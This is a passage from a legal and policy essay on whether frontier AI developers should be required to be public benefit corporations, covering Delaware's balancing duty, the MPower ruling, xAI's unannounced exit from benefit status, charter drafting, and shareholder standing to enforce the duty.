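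A mandate could place duties on both the parent company and a subsidiary. The law would add up spending across what Ball and Ramakrishnan call "closely related groups of entities" and require the group to do all of its frontier development in one named subsidiary, which would become a PBC. The parent would stay an ordinary corporation, with a narrower statutory duty not to overrule the subsidiary's safety decisions or withhold the money to carry them out. This would be harder to write than a duty on either company alone, but would leave the group less room to move frontier development between its companies.

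The statute would also have to cover reorganisations. In May 2026 Musk announced that xAI would cease to exist as a separate company (Mint, *Elon Musk is dissolving his AI company. What that means*). By July its X account had announced the new name SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). A duty that applied only to "the AI subsidiary" would no longer have applied to any company.

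### Why one state cannot easily impose the form

Anthropic is based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware. Under the internal affairs doctrine, the law of the state of incorporation governs directors' duties, so Delaware law determines what Anthropic's directors owe and to whom. Delaware could make the PBC form compulsory for its own corporations. California would have much more trouble imposing that requirement on Delaware corporations, as a dispute over a small software company showed.

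In February 2005, Examen, a Delaware corporation, agreed to merge with a subsidiary of the publisher Reed Elsevier. VantagePoint, a venture capital firm, held 83% of Examen's preferred shares and about 13.5% of all the votes. Under Delaware law and Examen's charter, all shareholders voted together and a majority could approve the merger, so VantagePoint could not stop it. Under California law, each class of shares would have voted separately, which would have given VantagePoint a veto.

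VantagePoint relied on section 2115 of California's Corporations Code. The section applied to a company chartered elsewhere if more than half of its business, measured by property, payroll and sales, was in California and people with California addresses held more than half of its voting shares. California then treated the company's charter as amended to follow many California rules, including the state's standard of care for directors. A state that imposed PBC duties on companies chartered elsewhere would be doing something very similar.

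Delaware's Supreme Court rejected VantagePoint's claim on practical and constitutional grounds in *VantagePoint Venture Partners 1996 v. Examen, Inc* (Holland, 2005). Holland reasoned that directors have a right to know in advance which law will apply to them, and shareholders to know what standard they can hold directors to. He also reasoned that a state has no interest in regulating the internal affairs of a corporation chartered elsewhere. He added that a company could meet section 2115's tests one year and fail them the next, so its shareholders' rights would keep changing. A state law requiring developers to be public benefit corporations would have the same weakness if it used a revenue or spending threshold.

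California courts have been inconsistent. In 1982, a California appeal court upheld section 2115's requirement that a Utah corporation use California's voting system for directors. Another panel doubted that decision in 2003, and Holland expected California's courts to side with Delaware. A commentary on JD Supra calls that uncertain, and Kirkland & Ellis' *Delaware Supreme Court Holds California Corporate Long-Arm Statute Violates Internal Affairs Doctrine* (2005) describes the question as not completely settled for private companies. Still, a drafter in Sacramento should expect to lose in Delaware's courts and might also lose in California's.

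A federal law avoids the conflict between states because Congress can set one standard for every covered company, either through a federal charter, as Warren and Jayapal propose, or by adding a duty to existing state charters. Holland's opinion itself allows an exception where the law of the state of incorporation conflicts with national policy on commerce. The bill should state explicitly that it overrides state corporate law, because federal courts have been reluctant to override it on their own.

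A state can instead set a condition on doing business. California, for example, could forbid any company to sell access to a frontier model in the state unless the company is a PBC. This would not rewrite a Delaware charter, since the company could choose to convert under Delaware's statute or stay out of the California market. But few developers could give up that market, and a court might decide that the choice was not real. A state would be on safer legal ground regulating how a company treats outsiders, because the internal affairs doctrine does not cover contracts or torts. SB 1047 took this approach by requiring developers to use reasonable care to avoid critical harms, such as mass casualties, and letting the attorney general sue for damages.

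### How a company leaves the form

Until 2020, the Delaware Code required a PBC to get the approval of two-thirds of its outstanding voting stock before removing the public benefit from its charter (*Certain amendments and mergers; votes required; appraisal rights*, 2019). Holders of just over a third of the shares could therefore block the change, and shares that were not voted counted against it. The same threshold applied to a merger that gave shareholders stock in a company without identical public benefit provisions. It did not apply to a merger that paid them only in cash, so a buyer with enough money could avoid the higher vote.

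The 2020 amendments removed these special votes. A company can now give up public benefit status under the ordinary rules for changing a charter, which generally require a proposal from the board and approval by a majority of the outstanding voting stock. In a company with 100 million voting shares, opponents of leaving now need 50 million to block it, up from about 33.4 million. The amendments made it equally easy to enter, and may have drawn in companies that would otherwise have stayed out for fear of being unable to leave. But they also made the form a weaker commitment. A charter can require a higher vote than the statute does. If Anthropic's charter doesn't, its founders, who hold 50.1% of the general votes, could presumably approve an exit by themselves once the board had proposed it.

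A PBC can also leave the form by merging into an ordinary corporation, again usually with a majority vote. The surviving company's charter need not mention a public benefit. A company can also reincorporate in another state, such as Nevada or Texas. Under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware's rules then no longer apply to its directors. If Delaware alone made the form compulsory, its frontier developers could move to Texas, where SpaceX is already incorporated.

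### How xAI left without anyone noticing

xAI began as an ordinary Nevada corporation on 9 March 2023, according to SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from the state's business portal. The next month it amended its charter and became a benefit corporation. The press learned of this later, and Gizmodo described xAI as following OpenAI and Anthropic into an unusual structure that put the public good alongside profit "on paper". The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report.

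In May 2024 xAI amended its charter again, ending its benefit status after about thirteen months, and did not announce the change. That November it joined a lawsuit against OpenAI and, according to the Future of Life Institute, described itself in court as a "Nevada benefit corporation". It repeated this outdated claim in May 2025, the same month that Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the form. The change became public only in August 2025.

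xAI had not hidden the amendment, which was in its charter filings. Apparently nobody outside the company was checking them. A missing annual report might have alerted someone, but a Delaware PBC need not publish one, so outsiders could take longer still to find out. The founders of a company that leaves will know immediately, as will its larger investors. The customers, employees and regulators who relied on its promise may not.

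No source shows that dropping benefit-corporation status led xAI to release a model it would otherwise have held back, so the case is weak evidence that the status had been restraining it. The case is stronger evidence about how a company can leave the status. A mandate should require a covered company to notify the regulator and the public well before it changes its charter, and bar the change for as long as the company develops frontier models. The bar would also have to apply to mergers and to anyone who buys the models. Otherwise, xAI could have remained a benefit corporation until SpaceX took it over in February 2026, and lost the status then.

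### Why a rule for volunteers empties the form

A company that can leave so easily will weigh the burdens of remaining a PBC against the benefits. Oldham's first California initiative would have added to those burdens while placing no new ones on ordinary corporations.

Suppose a PBC pays the commission $75 million a year in fees and loses another $200 million a year in sales while waiting for its approvals. It also gains $100 million a year from being a PBC, because some engineers and customers prefer a developer with a public mission. Giving up PBC status would save the company $175 million a year and require only a board proposal and a shareholder vote. Its directors could argue that leaving served the mission, since the money would pay for more safety research.

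The developers that care least about the mission would leave first, and the commission would end up supervising the most committed ones while their competitors released models without its approval. New companies would never become PBCs. A drafter could block last-minute exits by covering every developer that was a PBC on the day the bill appeared, but this would still leave out Google and Meta. A rule that covered every frontier developer, whatever its legal form, would remove this reason to leave.

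### What conversion would mean for investors

Covering every developer creates a different problem, because people who bought shares in an ordinary company would end up owning shares in a PBC. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, Anthropic told its investors that its public-benefit purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even at a cost to near-term shareholder value. Those investors could consider that when deciding what to pay, whereas shareholders in Alphabet or SpaceX bought without such a warning.

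Investors might lose little in everyday decisions, since the business judgment rule already lets an ordinary board spend money on safety. They could lose much more if somebody offered to buy the company at a high price, because a PBC's directors could refuse for the public's benefit. Investors would also lose their say over whether to convert. Before 2020, Delaware required two-thirds of the stock to approve a conversion, and shareholders who had not voted for it could demand that the company pay them cash for their shares at a fair value set by a court. But this right, called appraisal, generally did not extend to listed shares, so it would not have helped most investors in today's largest developers.

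A legislature could restore appraisal for a forced conversion, but this could be very expensive for the company. Before SpaceX's listing, Mint reported that SpaceX might be worth up to $2 trillion. If the holders of 5% of a company worth that much asked for cash, the company would owe them about $100 billion, which it might have to take from the same budget that pays for safety testing. Not offering appraisal would avoid this expense, but investors would probably challenge the law as an uncompensated taking of their property.

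A long transition period would reduce the harm, as would letting shareholders vote on whether to convert the whole company or spin off its AI business as a separate PBC. In a spin-off, each shareholder would hold shares in both companies, and those who disliked the new form could sell their AI shares and keep the rest. The spun-off developer would have outside shareholders from the start, so its former parent would no longer be the only one able to sue its directors.

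## Writing the duty and predicting how a court would review it

After deciding which board owes the duty, the drafter must decide what the duty requires and how closely a court will review the board's decisions. The easiest option is to borrow Delaware's PBC statute, which already governs Anthropic and OpenAI. Its balancing duty is less demanding than it sounds, because the statute protects almost any informed decision by directors who have no conflict of interest.

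### What Delaware's statute requires

Under section 362 of the Delaware Code, a PBC must be intended "to operate in a responsible and sustainable manner" and to produce a public benefit. The section defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on some group, community or interest other than the stockholders. The effect can be medical, scientific, technological, artistic or almost anything else. Both "making AI models safer" and "making AI models available sooner" would qualify.

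Companies have used this freedom to choose vague benefits. *AI Governance*, an essay by the venture capital fund Variant, notes that the food company Vital Farms lists "bringing joy to our customers" among its public benefits, and that Veeva promises to make the industries it serves "more productive". It is hard to imagine evidence that would prove either company had broken its promise. A mandate should therefore specify a benefit, for example "reducing the risk that the company's AI models cause catastrophic harm", and let companies add others.

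Section 365(a) requires directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. A developer whose charter mentions only faster scientific research must still consider a hospital that its model might help somebody attack, because the company's conduct would materially affect the hospital. But the section sets no weights, order of priority or method for balancing these interests.

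Section 365(b) limits the duty. Directors do not owe it to the people affected or to those meant to benefit, so the hospital could not sue them for balancing badly; only shareholders with a large enough stake can. A director is also deemed to have met the duty if the decision was informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision could therefore pass even if most sensible people would reject it, so long as one of them might have approved it.

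Directors of AI companies often own company stock. Under section 365(c), owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest unless it would create one in an ordinary corporation. A director with 1% of the shares could vote for a launch worth $1 billion to shareholders, gain about $10 million, and still count as disinterested.

Section 366 requires the board to send shareholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must give the board's objectives for the public benefit and for the people affected, its standards for measuring progress, the facts about that progress, and its assessment of how well the company did. The board chooses the objectives and judges its own success. If it chose "publish ten safety papers", it could report success for a period in which it released a model over its testers' objections. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) reports a complaint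 about this leeway from Greg Curtis, who runs the Holdfast Collective, Patagonia's nonprofit shareholder. A mandate could instead require a public statement within thirty days of every major release, listing the unresolved warnings and the board's reasons for going ahead.

### The first ruling on the duty

*Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) reports that Delaware's courts gave no direct guidance on PBC directors' duties until July 2026. That guidance came in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (Cook, 2026), a case about a company that lends to international students.

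The company, MPower Financing, needed $17 million in cash by 31 January 2025 to comply with the terms of its debts. Two of its lenders, which together held nearly $109 million of its debt and about a quarter of its stock, offered $20 million. In return, they could convert their existing debt into stock at a small fraction of the price in the last funding round, raising their stake to nearly 85%. The board gave the decision to three directors with no ties to the lenders. The three hired their own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for other offers and approved the deal. Shareholders with more than half of the stock had objected and asked for a vote, but never got one. Some shareholders sued the three directors, arguing that the directors' adviser should have searched harder for a better deal.

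Cook separated what directors are supposed to do (the standard of conduct) from how strictly a court checks whether they did it (the standard of review). When directors of an ordinary corporation sell control of it, they must seek the best price reasonably available, a rule called *Revlon* after a 1986 case. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would contradict the balance that section 365(a) requires. He thought a court might still review a PBC's change of control more strictly than its everyday decisions, by asking whether the directors' balancing was within the range of reasonableness. He left that question open because section 365(b) already protected the three directors.

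Cook treated section 365(b) as a safe harbor, so the shareholders had to allege facts that would take the directors outside it. They conceded that the three directors were disinterested. The statute does not define "informed", but the usual test for a business decision is gross negligence, which Delaware treats as close to recklessness, and the shareholders conceded that they had no evidence of it. Cook read the remaining condition, about a person of sound judgment, as a ban on waste. A company commits waste when it gives something away and gets nothing in return, and MPower had received the cash it needed.

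In *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, Greco and Guarnera (2026) describe section 365(b) as effectively a statutory business judgment rule. The section also protects people other than directors. The shareholders had accused the lenders of helping the directors breach their duties, and that claim failed because there was no underlying breach. An investor or cloud supplier that pressed an AI developer's board to release a model early could avoid liability in the same way.

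Cook did not say how much weight the students' interests should have had. In that sense, Latsonas was still right when he wrote, a month after the ruling, that Delaware's courts had not yet defined what the balance requires. The shareholders eventually argued that the directors had not balanced the interests at all, since no record showed that they had. Cook answered that this argument came too late. The lack of a record hurt the shareholders more than the directors, because Cook also said that the shareholders had to supply the facts themselves and could have asked for the company's records before suing.

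One part of the reasoning could hinder a shareholder suing over safety. Cook wrote that, even under the stricter review, the shareholders had to allege that the directors failed to inform themselves about the three interests they must balance, whereas their complaint concerned only price. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026), a law firm's note, reads this as requiring a failure on all three. Under that reading, a shareholder who proved that a board had ignored its safety testers would also have to prove that it had ignored its revenue, which no board does. A later court would probably avoid that result, because a board that never looked at one of the interests cannot have balanced it against the others. A drafter could remove the doubt by stating that failure to consider any one of the interests is enough.

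### Why directors would rarely pay damages

A board that approves a release without reading the safety report falls outside the safe harbor, and its directors have breached the duty of care. They probably still won't owe damages, because most large companies' charters contain an exculpation clause, which waives damages for careless decisions. The clause does not cover disloyalty or bad faith, so a shareholder seeking damages has to prove one of those.

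Section 365(c) makes that harder because, unless a director has a conflict of interest, a failure to balance does not count as disloyalty or bad faith for purposes of exculpation or when a company reimburses directors for their legal costs. In the MPower case, Cook did not need to rule on exculpation, but he said he would almost certainly have found that the shareholders had failed to allege bad faith.

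A court could still order a careless board to hold a model back, since exculpation protects directors only from money damages. The safe harbor goes further because a director who qualifies for it has not breached their duty, so a court has no breach to correct.

The rule in section 365(c) applies "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". A mandate could use this exception, without any change to Delaware's statute, by requiring every covered developer's charter to treat a failure to balance as bad faith. Directors who ignored the public's interests altogether could then owe damages, while the safe harbor would still protect directors who read the warning and overrode it.

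The board of every Delaware corporation, PBC or not, also has a duty of oversight. It must try to monitor the risks critical to the company's business. A board that does not try breaches its duty of loyalty, so exculpation does not protect it. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* argues that for AI companies these risks increasingly include harm to users. The slides give the example of *Raine v. OpenAI*, an August 2025 suit over the GPT-4o model, in which OpenAI allegedly overrode its safety team's request for more testing time to launch before a competitor. A board with no system for hearing such requests could face a serious risk of liability. A board that hears the request, discusses it and refuses is much safer, because the duty requires directors to consider the risk but lets them decide how to respond.

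### An invented release decision

In a hypothetical case, a developer that is a Delaware PBC has a finished model. Its testers estimate that releasing it now carries a 5% chance of an accident that does $50 billion of harm to the public. Three more months of work would cut the chance to 1% but cost the company $1.2 billion in profit.

| | Release now | Wait three months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected public harm | $2.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
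| Profit given up | None | $1.2 billion |
| Total expected cost | $2.5 billion | $1.7 billion |

Waiting prevents $2 billion of expected harm, so it leaves society $800 million better off, ignoring what users would gain from having the model sooner. The board reads the testers' report, questions them for an afternoon, hears from the sales staff and records that it has considered shareholders, the public and the company's mission. It then votes five to two to release the model now. Several directors own stock, but none has any other interest in the launch.

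A shareholder who sued would probably lose at the first hearing. The directors had the estimates, so they were informed. Their stock does not make them interested. The company kept $1.2 billion in profit that it would otherwise have given up, so the decision was not waste. The judge could dismiss the case without comparing the $2 billion with the $1.2 billion, even if he or she thought the decision was terrible.

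If section 365(b) is read as a ban on waste, as Cook reads it, the result might be the same even if the chance of an accident were 50%, because the test for waste concerns what the company gets in return. The words of the statute do not require this reading. One could easily argue that no person of sound judgment would accept an even chance of a disaster to launch three months earlier. Cook was dealing with a loan, where harm to outsiders was not in dispute, and a court facing a reckless AI release might read the same words differently. A drafter who wants courts to do so should write that into the statute, for instance by denying the safe harbor to any decision that knowingly exposes the public to a substantial risk of catastrophe.

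If two directors had changed their minds and the board had voted to wait, a shareholder could have sued over the lost $1.2 billion. That suit would also fail, because the directors would again be informed and disinterested, and waiting would have reduced the company's risk of lawsuits, regulation and disgrace. The same legal duty applies to either vote and does not determine which one the board should choose.

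The outcome could change if a director had a side contract that paid a bonus for launching the model by June, or if the board approved the release in ten minutes without asking for the test results. Those facts would also put the directors of an ordinary corporation at legal risk, because the business judgment rule requires the same honesty and preparation from them.

Greco and Guarnera advise PBC boards to record in their minutes that they considered each of the three interests. This is sensible for directors who want to avoid liability, and it might force someone to put the safety report on the agenda. But a well-advised board will record that it considered the public benefit whatever it decides, so a regulator should not take that record as evidence that the public's interests affected the vote.

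### What the duty permits

A defender of the public benefit corporation form can accept all of this and reply that the duty is valuable because of what it permits. On this view, a board that wants to wait can do so without fear of its shareholders, and that benefit justifies the latitude that also protects a careless board.

How much this adds depends on what an ordinary board could have done. Suppose the invented developer would end up paying for a tenth of any damage. Waiting would then save its shareholders $200 million in expected costs but lose them $1.2 billion in profit. Waiting would pay for itself only if the company bore at least 60% of the harm. An ordinary board would therefore need some other business reason to wait, but the business judgment rule makes one easy to give, so the board would almost certainly win in court too.

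An ordinary board that openly recorded "we will never recover this money, and we are giving it up to protect the public" would invite the objection that defeated craigslist's poison pill. A PBC's board could safely record the same reason. It would not have to present concern for the public as a long-term commercial strategy, and an executive who wanted an early launch could not tell the board that the law required one.

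*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* recounts Hart and Zingales's argument that boards wrongly believe they must maximise shareholder value. If they are right, such candor would help. But the largest AI developers can afford excellent legal advice, and their directors are probably less likely than most to be confused about what they may do. Delaware also already lets any company adopt the form, so a mandate would add this protection only at companies that had not chosen it. Some of their directors may want to be cautious but fear shareholders, and the protection would be useful only to them, since it would not make other directors want to be cautious.

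The permission matters more when somebody wants to buy the company. Suppose one bidder offers $110 billion for an AI developer and plans to close its safety team, while another offers $100 billion and would keep it. If the directors of an ordinary corporation had decided to sell, they would generally have to take the higher offer. Leo Strine, a Delaware judge whose article Cook quotes, wrote that an ordinary board in this position cannot consider which bidder would be the more responsible owner. A PBC's board could openly take the lower offer, even though shareholders would receive $10 billion less. Wachtell Lipton (2026), a law firm, writes that directors selling control of a PBC "can and must" do this balancing.

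Even this advantage has become smaller. As Greco and Guarnera explain, Delaware's 2025 amendment to section 144 of its corporate law protects many sales of control by ordinary corporations if disinterested directors approve them in good faith and without gross negligence. Ordinary boards can therefore defend themselves more easily against a claim that they should have found a better price. They would probably still struggle if they admitted taking $10 billion less for the public's sake, since deliberately disregarding a duty to shareholders is hard to describe as good faith. The PBC form keeps its advantage when directors openly accept a lower price to benefit the public.

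The same freedom would let a PBC's board choose the less responsible buyer. In the MPower case, a dispute almost entirely about money, it protected directors who handed control to two lenders over the objections of shareholders who held most of the stock.

### Stronger wordings

A legislature that wants the duty to do more than permit caution has to word it so that a court can check whether a board complied. The table shows how several possible wordings would apply to the hypothetical board that released its model early.

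| Wording of the duty | What a court could check | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware's balance | Whether the directors were informed and disinterested, and the company got something in return | Release stands |
| General public benefit, with an outside standard for reporting | Mostly the same, and whether the company used such a standard in its report | Release probably stands |
| Reasonable balance, with no safe harbor | Whether the balance fell outside the range of reasonableness | Uncertain |
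| Safety ranked above profit | Whether the directors put profit first | Breach if the minutes give profit as the reason |
| No release without an independent finding | Whether the finding existed on the day of release | Breach if there was no finding |

The model statute's general public benefit would prevent a developer from choosing a trivial mission. But requiring a positive impact "taken as a whole" lets a company offset a dangerous release with its contributions to medicine and education. The outside standard would help people compare companies if someone wrote one suited to AI. A general-purpose standard might cover a developer's electricity use and treatment of staff but not its release decisions. In any case, the standard applies to the yearly report, which the developer may publish months after releasing a model.

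A statute could instead keep Delaware's balance and change the standard of review. Cook's stricter test, if it exists, would apply to changes of control, but a legislature could extend it to major releases and remove the safe harbor for them. The court would then have to examine the numbers. In the invented case, releasing early is better for society if the chance of an accident is below 3.4% rather than the assumed 5%, because waiting would then prevent less expected harm than the $1.2 billion it costs. Testers can rarely tell a 3% risk from a 5% one, so a judge who respects reasonable but debatable choices might well let the release stand. If the possible harm were $1 trillion, waiting would prevent $40 billion of expected harm for the same $1.2 billion, and the board would find an early release much harder to defend. Reasonableness review would therefore catch only lopsided decisions.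 It would also require judges to hear experts disagree about the probability of events that have never happened.

Ranking safety above profit goes further. Latsonas notes that OpenAI has already accepted a rule that puts its mission first in safety and security decisions. Under a rule like this, the invented board could not record that the profit outweighed the risk without admitting a breach. A better-advised board would record a different reason, perhaps that an early release would reveal flaws sooner or keep a less careful competitor from taking the lead. Those reasons might be sincere, and a court would usually give the directors the benefit of the doubt.

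The ranking also needs a threshold. Every capable model carries some risk, so an absolute priority for safety, read literally, would prevent directors from ever releasing one. A drafter might limit the priority to cases of "a substantial risk of mass casualties or comparable economic harm". The drafter should also state that the safe harbor in section 365(b) does not apply. Otherwise the company will argue that a release decision involves the balancing requirement and that its directors were informed and disinterested, so the safe harbor protects them.

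A duty written as a fixed condition leaves the least room for argument. For example, a charter could provide that the company "shall not release a covered model until an independent evaluator has certified that it meets the published safety criteria". Variant recommends this kind of wording because a court can compare it with the facts. The judge would need only the dates of the certificate and the release. Directors who knowingly violated the charter could not defend that as a business judgment, and exculpation probably would not help them, since a knowing violation looks like bad faith. A shareholder who learned of the plan in time could ask for an order stopping the release, which would be far more useful to the public than damages after an accident.

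The evaluator must have the power to block a release, because a board that only has to consult the evaluator can ignore its advice. The drafter also has to define "release". The term might include a limited preview for selected customers, a modified version of an approved model, or use by the company's own engineers, and a developer in a hurry will look for whichever one the clause omits. Courts tend to read such clauses literally. Variant describes the case of The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company whose charter required a two-thirds vote for certain changes. In 2024 Delaware's Court of Chancery let the company move its incorporation to Nevada on a simple majority, because the clause did not mention a move out of state.

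A charter condition also lasts only as long as shareholders want to keep it. Variant cites a 2024 study by Jens Dammann of all nineteen PBCs trading on American markets, which found that only four required more than the normal vote to weaken their stated mission. A statute could forbid companies from removing the condition. It could also let a regulator update the criteria, so that models whose main danger turned out to be hacking would not be tested only for biological weapons.

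Even with good criteria, the evaluator might certify the hypothetical model although the testers' 5% estimate concerned a danger the criteria did not cover. The board would then have met the condition, and only the balancing duty would still apply to its decision. A drafter could combine the two approaches by setting fixed conditions for dangers that evaluators know how to test. For warnings about anything else, courts would review the board's decision for reasonableness, without the safe harbor. The fixed conditions would not depend on the PBC form, since Alphabet could put the same clause in an ordinary charter.

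## Giving someone the power to enforce the duty

A drafter must also decide who can take a board to court for ignoring the duty. Under section 367 of the Delaware Code, only shareholders who, alone or together, own at least 2% of the company's outstanding shares on the day they file have that right, called standing. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%, as it is at any company worth more than $100 million.

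### How much stock a plaintiff needs

Shareholders of an unlisted company must hold 2% of its shares to qualify to enforce the duty, but $2 million of shares is enough once the company is listed. Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on 19 November 2026, their first day of trading, so an investor needed 20,583 shares to reach $2 million. The Paypers (2026) put the company's market value at about $1.3 trillion, so a 2% stake would have cost $26 billion. That is roughly 268 million shares, more than any of the seven co-founders held in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At this valuation, going public made it 13,000 times cheaper to qualify.

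OpenAI is still unlisted, and at its March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, 2% is about $17 billion. The Paypers reports that OpenAI has since sought a valuation of $1.25 trillion, which would raise the figure to $25 billion. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds a larger stake, which Variant values at around $130 billion, but it already controls the company and has little need to sue it.

Shareholders can pool their stakes, so a thousand people with 21 Anthropic shares each, worth about $2,040 per person, could sue together. A group of employees could do the same, since The Paypers expected the listing to make thousands of current and former staff millionaires on paper. A few testers whose warning the board overrode might therefore have standing, although they would be suing their own employer and would have to be careful with confidential documents.

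Standing under Section 367 depends on share ownership, whether or not the shares carry votes. Alongside its listing, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of non-voting stock to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Each of them can presumably sue Anthropic's directors for neglecting the public benefit, and two of them compete with Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic created to protect its mission, presumably cannot sue, because it holds a single share of a special class that, according to Anthropic, has no economic rights. The trust can, however, remove most of the directors.

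Open Casebook notes that Delaware sets no minimum stake for an ordinary derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. The owner of one Anthropic share can therefore sue the directors for enriching themselves, but not for failing to balance. Small shareholders once had a possible way around the minimum for balancing suits. The version of section 367 in Delaware Code's *Derivative suits* (2019) mentioned only derivative suits, so a small shareholder could have argued that a suit in their own name was exempt. The current version covers every type of action.

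Plaintiffs in a derivative suit must also have owned stock when the board made the decision they are challenging. A safety group could not buy $2 million of shares after a reckless release and then sue over it. Plaintiffs generally have to keep their shares until the case ends, so a merger that replaces those shares can end the suit.

Warren's bill sets a 2% minimum with no dollar alternative, so it would be much harder to use against Anthropic than Delaware's statute. A mandate that relies on shareholders to enforce the duty should set a fixed dollar minimum for both listed and unlisted developers, valuing unlisted shares at the price in the latest funding round. It should also override any higher minimum in state law, because Texas, where SpaceX is incorporated, lets a listed company require shareholders to hold up to 3% of its shares before bringing a derivative suit.

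### How a lawsuit would proceed

Suppose an investor with $3 million of stock in a listed PBC suspects that the company launched a model over its testers' objections. The company's board is the hypothetical one described earlier, which accepted a 5% chance of an accident rather than give up $1.2 billion in profit.

The investor would normally first ask for the company's records. Delaware lets shareholders inspect them for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. In March 2025 the state limited this right mostly to formal documents, including board minutes and the material directors received for their meetings. Shareholders can now rarely get emails or chat messages unless the company failed to keep proper minutes or they can show a compelling need.

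The testers' report went to the hypothetical board, so the investor could probably obtain it. If managers had withheld the report from the board, they would have behaved worse, but the minutes would contain no record of it. A mandate could fix this by requiring the company to give its board every unresolved safety warning in writing. The investor should also expect the minutes to favor the board, since a well-advised board will have recorded how it balanced the competing interests.

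The investor's next obstacle is the demand requirement. A legal claim on the company's behalf belongs to the company, so its board normally decides whether to bring it. The investor must ask the board to sue, or show that asking would be futile because at least half of the directors benefited personally, face a substantial likelihood of liability or are not independent of someone in either position. Futility will be hard to show for directors without a conflict of interest, because they will rarely owe damages for balancing interests badly, for the reasons given in the last section. If the investor asks and the directors refuse, the court will usually treat the refusal as a business judgment, which leaves the decision to sue over a model's release with the board that released it.

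An investor could try to avoid the demand requirement by arguing that the directors violated the investor's own rights rather than harmed the company. Section 367 refers to suits of this kind, but it does not specify when a failure to balance would qualify as one. A mandate should state that suits over the balancing duty do not require demand.

The investor must then describe specific facts that, if true, would amount to a breach. Nobody has questioned the directors under oath yet, so the investor depends on press reports and whatever the records request produced. The MPower shareholders lost at this stage. Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* notes that Cook did not define the stricter test that might apply to a sale of control, so a future plaintiff challenging one will also have to guess what facts would satisfy it.

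Even an investor who overcomes these obstacles may find that damages are the wrong remedy, because in a derivative suit the directors pay them to the company. The hypothetical release added $1.2 billion to the company's profit and put the risk mostly on outsiders, so if no accident follows, the company has no loss for the directors to repay. If an accident does follow, any damages still go to the company rather than to the hospital that someone used the model to attack.

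An order stopping the release would be more useful. Variant calls such an order the only remedy, but Delaware's PBC statute does not limit remedies this way. To get an order before trial, the investor has to show a reasonable chance of winning, a harm that money could not repair, and that stopping the launch would do less damage than allowing it. A threatened catastrophe would easily meet the second condition. But a company has five business days to answer a records request, and if it refuses, the dispute over the records alone can last months, by which time customers would be using the model. Shareholders could use this remedy only if the mandate required developers to announce a major release, and any unresolved warnings about it, some weeks in advance.

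### What courts have decided so far

No court appears to have ruled on whether a PBC's directors struck an acceptable balance. In June 2026 Variant counted four listed Delaware PBCs that had faced shareholder suits, but none of the suits was about that balance. Variant cites Elon Musk's 2024 suit against OpenAI as the only attempt to hold a company to its mission. A jury decided in May 2026 that Musk had sued too late, so the court dismissed the case without deciding whether the mission was enforceable. Musk said he would appeal.

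The MPower ruling that July did not settle the question either, because Cook dismissed the case before taking any evidence on how the directors had balanced competing interests. Simmerman and colleagues add that he seemed to think the directors' process would also have passed a stricter test.

The short record may partly reflect how few PBCs are listed, since hardly anyone can afford 2% of a large private company. Anthropic's listing gives far more people standing, and a suit over a release decision now seems more likely than it did a year ago, though it would still be hard to win. Goldblatt argues in *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* that OpenAI's broad public mission, combined with a profit motive that the law now accepts, leaves no benchmark for testing how its directors balance the two. That benchmark would have to come from a more precise duty, not from giving more people standing.

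### Why an investor would sue to reduce profits

The investor in this example has $3 million in a company that just made an extra $1.2 billion, which would please most people in that position.

One reply is that large investors own shares in nearly every listed company. A pension fund might own 1% of each, including the developer. The early release would earn the fund $12 million through its shares in the developer, but it would also add $2 billion of expected harm to the public. If three-quarters of that harm fell on other listed companies, as lost sales and repair costs, the fund's expected loss would be $15 million, so it would be better off if the developer waited. The fund might also recover some of the $12 million after a delay, because customers who left the developer would go to Google or Microsoft, which the fund also partly owns.

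The argument depends heavily on who is harmed, because diversified investors are a reasonable stand-in for business as a whole but not for the public. If less than 60% of the harm fell on listed companies, the fund would still profit from the early release (ignoring the customers who switch), so it would have little financial reason to object to a release that mainly endangered patients and households. A better model might also make other companies in the portfolio more productive, in which case the fund would want the launch sooner.

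James McRitchie, a shareholder advocate, sued Meta and its directors to try to establish a legal duty to protect the interests of diversified investors. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit, supported the suit, according to *DE Chancery Confirms Fiduciary Duties are Firm-Specific* (2024). Institutional investors held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and McRitchie argued that directors who owe duties to "stockholders" must therefore serve investors who own the whole market. On this theory, Meta's board could not raise the company's profits in ways that cost the rest of the economy more than Meta gained.

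McRitchie alleged that Meta did so by keeping people engaged in ways that harmed teenagers' mental health and users' safety. He pointed out that the board had highlighted $5 billion of safety spending, while Meta had spent $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021. He also claimed that Mark Zuckerberg and the other directors had a conflict of interest because they held so much Meta stock. He suggested that if the court thought the theory too sweeping for every company, it could apply it only to those with an outsized effect on the economy. That category would probably include the leading AI developers.

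Judge Laster of the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), holding that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that particular company, not as owners of their other investments. He called state corporate law "a poor vehicle for addressing externalities", because companies that disliked a strict Delaware rule could incorporate in another state. He thought corporate law helps mainly by requiring directors to obey the other laws that restrict such harms.

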